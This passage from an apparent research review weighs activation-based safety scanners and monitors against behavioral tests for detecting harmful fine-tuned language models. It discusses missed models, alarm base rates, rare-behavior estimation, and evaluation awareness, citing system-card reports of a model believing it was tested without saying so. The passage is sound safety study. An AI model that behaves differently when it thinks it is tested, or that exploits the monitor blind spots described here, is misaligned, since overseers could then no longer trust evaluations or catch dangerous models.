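Two of the four errors look like faults in the labels. Mistral-7B-Instruct was labeled a safe chat model, but AMS rated it critical, and it complied with 95% of the harmful requests. AMS also rated a modified Llama model critical instead of the expected warning, and that model complied 93% of the time. The other two errors are more serious, because AMS passed modified models that complied 97% and 100% of the time.

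One can also judge the scanner by the models' behavior instead of their labels. Eight of the 14 models complied with at least 75% of the requests. With its standard thresholds, AMS flagged six of these and passed two, a false negative rate of 25%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 65%.

Across all 14 models, separation on the harmful-content prompts had a Pearson correlation of −0.546 with compliance (p = 0.043), but the rank correlation was −0.42 and not statistically significant. Most of this relationship comes from the difference between ordinary chat models and the rest. The six chat models that passed complied between 5% and 57% of the time, and in Messenger's figures their separation has almost no rank correlation with compliance (about 0.1). A pass is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will comply.

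The separation is also noisy, since each concept has only 32 prompts. When Messenger resampled the pairs, the typical 95% interval was 3.4 wide, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the pass threshold of 3.5. One Llama model scored 8.37, outside its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. If AMS applied its pass threshold to the lower end, it would stop passing the two models it missed, but also four of the six chat models.

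Messenger credits Tier 2 with catching one of the two missed models, because the direction's similarity to the trusted copy fell as low as 0.70 at some layers. But at the layer with the clearest separation, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%. Both values are within the stated limits, so applying the rule strictly at that layer would have passed this model too.

Neither tier could detect the change in the model that complied 97% of the time. Its separation was 5.45, close to that of the original chat model, and stayed above 4 at every layer tested. Its direction was also intact. Messenger concludes that probing activations alone can't detect such a model. This is probably too broad, because AMS takes one kind of measurement at one token. Comparing the two models' weights, or their activations on ordinary text, might still reveal the edit, but inferring the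 97% compliance rate from that comparison would be much harder.

The scan took 10 to 40 seconds per model and the behavioral test took 2 to 3 minutes, so the scan saved about two minutes but missed a problem that the longer test directly reveals. Messenger argues that a scan is harder to cheat, because a developer could train a model to refuse well-known test prompts and comply with others. The concern is reasonable, but none of the 14 models was known to have such training, so the study doesn't show that AMS would catch a model trained this way.

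### How many alarms would be right?

More than half of the models in the AMS test complied with most harmful requests. Dangerous models are probably much rarer among the fine-tunes that a company or a model hub checks, so with the same error rates, a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

The trait-space monitor of Nghiem and colleagues makes a good example because its error rates were low. In the main test it missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. If p is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, then

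share of alarms that are right = 0.982p / (0.982p + 0.020(1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 checkpoints.

| Share dangerous | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (as in the main test) | 4,517 | 108 | 98% |
| 10% | 982 | 180 | 85% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. When only 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, there are 99 safe ones for each dangerous one, so even a 2% false positive rate produces about twice as many false alarms as correct alarms.

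The 2% figure is uncertain because it comes from five false alarms among 251 safe checkpoints. If these checkpoints were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.6%. If 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, between 18% and 60% of alarms would be correct across that range. The real uncertainty is larger because the checkpoints came from only 36 training runs.

By the same arithmetic, if 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, only about two of the 9,704 unflagged checkpoints would be dangerous, or 0.02%. The drop from 1% to 0.02% depends on the monitor's low false negative rate. Before recalibration, the same monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen2.5 14B and raised no false alarms. For a model like that, a checkpoint that passes still has a 1% chance of being dangerous.

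### Predicting behavior from behavior

A developer could also run a small set of behavioral tests instead of a full one and extrapolate from the results. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a fine-tuned model misbehaves in the domain of its training data, such as medical advice, and uses this to predict how often it will misbehave in another domain, such as do-it-yourself advice.

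Their method first converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, written Φ⁻¹(rate). A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. They then fit a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in new domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in training domain)

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the training domain, its predicted value in the new domain is −0.5, which corresponds to a rate of 31%. If the rate in the training domain is 84%, the predicted value is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, which corresponds to 54%.

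The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic advice, varying the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each pair of domains, the resulting models fell close to a single line, despite coming from different model families. The researchers then fitted the line on four models to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Sycophancy was probably easier to predict because it occurred at nearly the same rate in every domain, so the rate measured in one domain was already a good prediction for another.

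The line does not fit every model. For models trained on extreme-sports advice and tested on medical advice, the slope β was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B but between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. The slope also depends on which layers the training changes. With medical advice for training and do-it-yourself advice for testing, it was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Someone who downloads a finished model may not know which layers its maker trained.

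LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar slopes for Qwen2.5-14B. This agrees with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that the choice between them mattered little for bad medical advice. But they also found that the choice mattered a great deal for insecure code. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test insecure code, so their lines may not apply to it.

Like the trait-space monitor, this forecast needs a calibration set of fine-tunes with measured behavior. For each new model, it also needs samples from one domain. About 100 replies are enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. The forecast doesn't need access to the model's activations, so an outside tester could use it on a model available only through an online service.

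The trait-space monitor's advantage is that it uses neutral prompts and doesn't require the tester to know the subject of the training data. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results don't show which forecast is more accurate. Any claim that an internal check saves work should include a comparison with a small behavioral test like this one.

### Behaviors too rare to sample

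Small behavioral tests are least useful for rare behaviors. If a behavior appears in a share p of replies, the chance of not seeing it in n independent replies is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A test needs about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of observing, at least once, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies. In general, it needs roughly 3/p replies, where p is the behavior's rate. A test like Messenger's, with one reply to each of 20 requests, would have about a 5% chance of finding no harmful replies even if the true rate were 14%. A service that answers a million requests a day would produce a 1-in-10,000 behavior about 100 times.

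An internal monitor may also miss rare behaviors, because it is usually calibrated on sampled replies. Nghiem and colleagues measured each checkpoint with 72 questions, so the smallest nonzero rate they could record was about 1.4%. Such data give a regression little information about behaviors that occur once in 10,000 replies.

Even very large samples have this limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to be useful, but the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

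A behavior may be rare because few prompts cause it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case in transformers with one, two or four layers. They built random prompts from eight kinds of text, such as Spanish words or Python code, and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found these by running about 4.3 billion random prompts, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

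Some methods search for prompts that produce a given token, then correct for sampling those prompts more often than they normally occur (importance sampling). Another method works on activations and doesn't need to find such a prompt. It splits each recorded activation into a part a along a chosen direction and a remainder b, then combines every a with every b.

Suppose the model outputs the token when a + b is above 5, and three prompts give the pairs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 0). None of these pairs sums to more than 5. But pairing every a with every b gives nine combinations, and one of them, 3 + 3, is above 5, so the estimated probability is 1/9. With 65,536 prompts, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate very small probabilities.

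The activation method treats a and b as independent. If a large a never occurs with a large b in real activations, the combination 3 + 3 is impossible and the estimate is too high. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than the activation method, though both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation methods because it may be impossible to find prompts that trigger some dangerous behaviors.

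Parulekar and Liu replace the assumption of independence with a series of easier steps. Their method finds activations that come somewhat close to producing the token, then looks among similar ones for some that come closer, and repeats this. If one activation in ten passes each of six steps, the estimated probability is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. That bias may suit a safety screen, since underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it.

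Both studies predict a single token in very small models. They are the clearest evidence that activations can help estimate probabilities too low to measure by sampling, but estimating how often a large model will help with a crime is a much harder task.

**Rare replies.** A behavior can also be rare because a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When 10,000 replies were randomly sampled for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

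This increase may partly reflect mistakes by the judge model. A judge that mislabeled one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. The estimated probability of a harmful reply to each request is more informative than whether one ever appeared.

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers draw replies from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then give each harmful reply the weight

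weight = (probability of the reply in the original model) / (probability in the altered copy)

and divide the sum of the weights by the number of samples. Suppose 50 of 500 sampled replies are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely in the original model. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The researchers found that such estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

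This method combines an internal edit with behavioral sampling, since the altered copy is a steered version of the model. It requires access to the weights and still needs hundreds of replies per request, plus a judge to score them. The estimates changed by several orders of magnitude when the researchers reworded a request, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk from similar prompts.

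**Extrapolating to more prompts.** Jones and colleagues address this by studying how the riskiest prompt's probability of producing the behavior rises as the set of prompts grows. They convert each prompt's probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. For instance, if the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1.5% among 1,000, extending the line gives about 8% among 10,000.

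In the misuse tests, forecasts made from 900 prompts for a set of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is precise enough to warn of a problem but not to estimate a rate closely. Most of the tests used the probability that the model would produce a specific harmful text or keyword. This takes only one forward pass to calculate, but it may differ from how often the model gives useful harmful instructions.

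*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts rare-event methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare, severe behavior without access to a model's internals. Its estimates for 12 models varied a great deal with the distribution of prompts, so the probability of a rare behavior means little without specifying the prompts it refers to.

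### Triage, alarm and clearance

Whether an internal check is good enough depends on how a developer uses the result. A developer can use it to decide which models to test first (triage), to stop or investigate a model that the check flags (alarm), or to release a model without further tests when the check finds nothing (clearance).

**Triage** needs only a useful ranking. Suppose a model hub receives 10,000 fine-tunes, of which 100 are dangerous, and can thoroughly test the behavior of only about 300. Testing 300 at random would find about three dangerous models. If the trait-space monitor had the same error rates as in the main test, it would flag 296 models, and testing those would find about 98 dangerous ones. Even if the monitor missed half of the dangerous models, testing would find 50. Triage requires evidence that the check ranks new models better than chance and better than a behavioral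 test that uses equally little compute. Models that the check ranks low remain untested, and the hub should label them as untested.

Messenger recommends AMS for triage but also advises behavioral tests for every model that passes, so the scan saves testing time only on the models it rejects. If AMS scanned the same 10,000 fine-tunes and caught three-quarters of the dangerous ones, the scans would take 28 to 111 hours and avoid 75 behavioral tests. At 2 to 3 minutes per test, skipping those tests would save less than four hours. With a large benchmark that takes 30 to 60 minutes per model, it would save 38 to 75 hours, so the scan might save roughly as much time as it takes.

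**An alarm** needs a low false positive rate on the harmless edits people ordinarily make. How low depends on what happens after the alarm. An alarm that is right a third of the time may be acceptable if it leads to a behavioral test, but if it automatically blocks uploads, two of every three blocked models would be harmless. AMS raised no alarm on the six chat models with lower compliance, but a sample that small is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39%. Setting an alarm threshold therefore requires a large set of benign fine-tunes, including long training runs and unusual subjects.

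**Clearance** needs the strongest evidence, because nothing later in the process will catch a mistake. Showing with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models would require testing it on about 300 independent dangerous models without a miss. AMS missed two of eight. The main test of the trait-space monitor included 217 dangerous checkpoints, but these came from only 24 training runs, and the monitor missed four of them.

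An internal check would have to be tested on a large and varied set of models, including models with new kinds of edits, models that misbehave only in certain situations, and models whose makers tried to defeat the check. Variety matters because internal signals and behavior can mismatch for several reasons, and a check that handles one may fail on another. A model can also pass both behavioral tests and static internal audits but still misbehave when its activations are slightly perturbed.

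No internal check described here is well enough supported to clear a model on its own. Behavioral tests can also miss rare behaviors, and some models can detect that they are being tested, so passing a test does not prove that a model is safe. But behavioral tests measure the behavior directly, and their statistical limits are easier to state. Replacing them with an internal check would add uncertainty about whether the signal still predicts behavior after a new edit.

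### Internal signals in recent system cards

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model, Anthropic describes experimenting with interpretability methods, including SAE features, "as practical tools for investigating model behavior". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from the same assessment, in which networks that turn activations into text revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The researchers then checked these findings with independent methods.

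The card for Claude Mythos Preview lists large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, gives "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass" as examples of the SAE features Anthropic examined. Such monitoring could help investigators choose which transcripts to read. The transcripts already contain the model's behavior, so the activations help to interpret that behavior rather than predict it.

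Anthropic has also used internal signals to judge how far to trust behavioral tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scored each transcript for signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

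cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. This is an important gap. If awareness made the model behave better, the audit would underestimate the risk, and if it made no difference to harmful behavior, the 43% figure would be much less worrying. One would have to compare behavior with and without the awareness to find out, which again requires sampling.

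Anthropic combines many kinds of evidence to judge overall risk. The argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) includes separate claims about the models' covert capabilities, experience with earlier models, the training process, and the alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.
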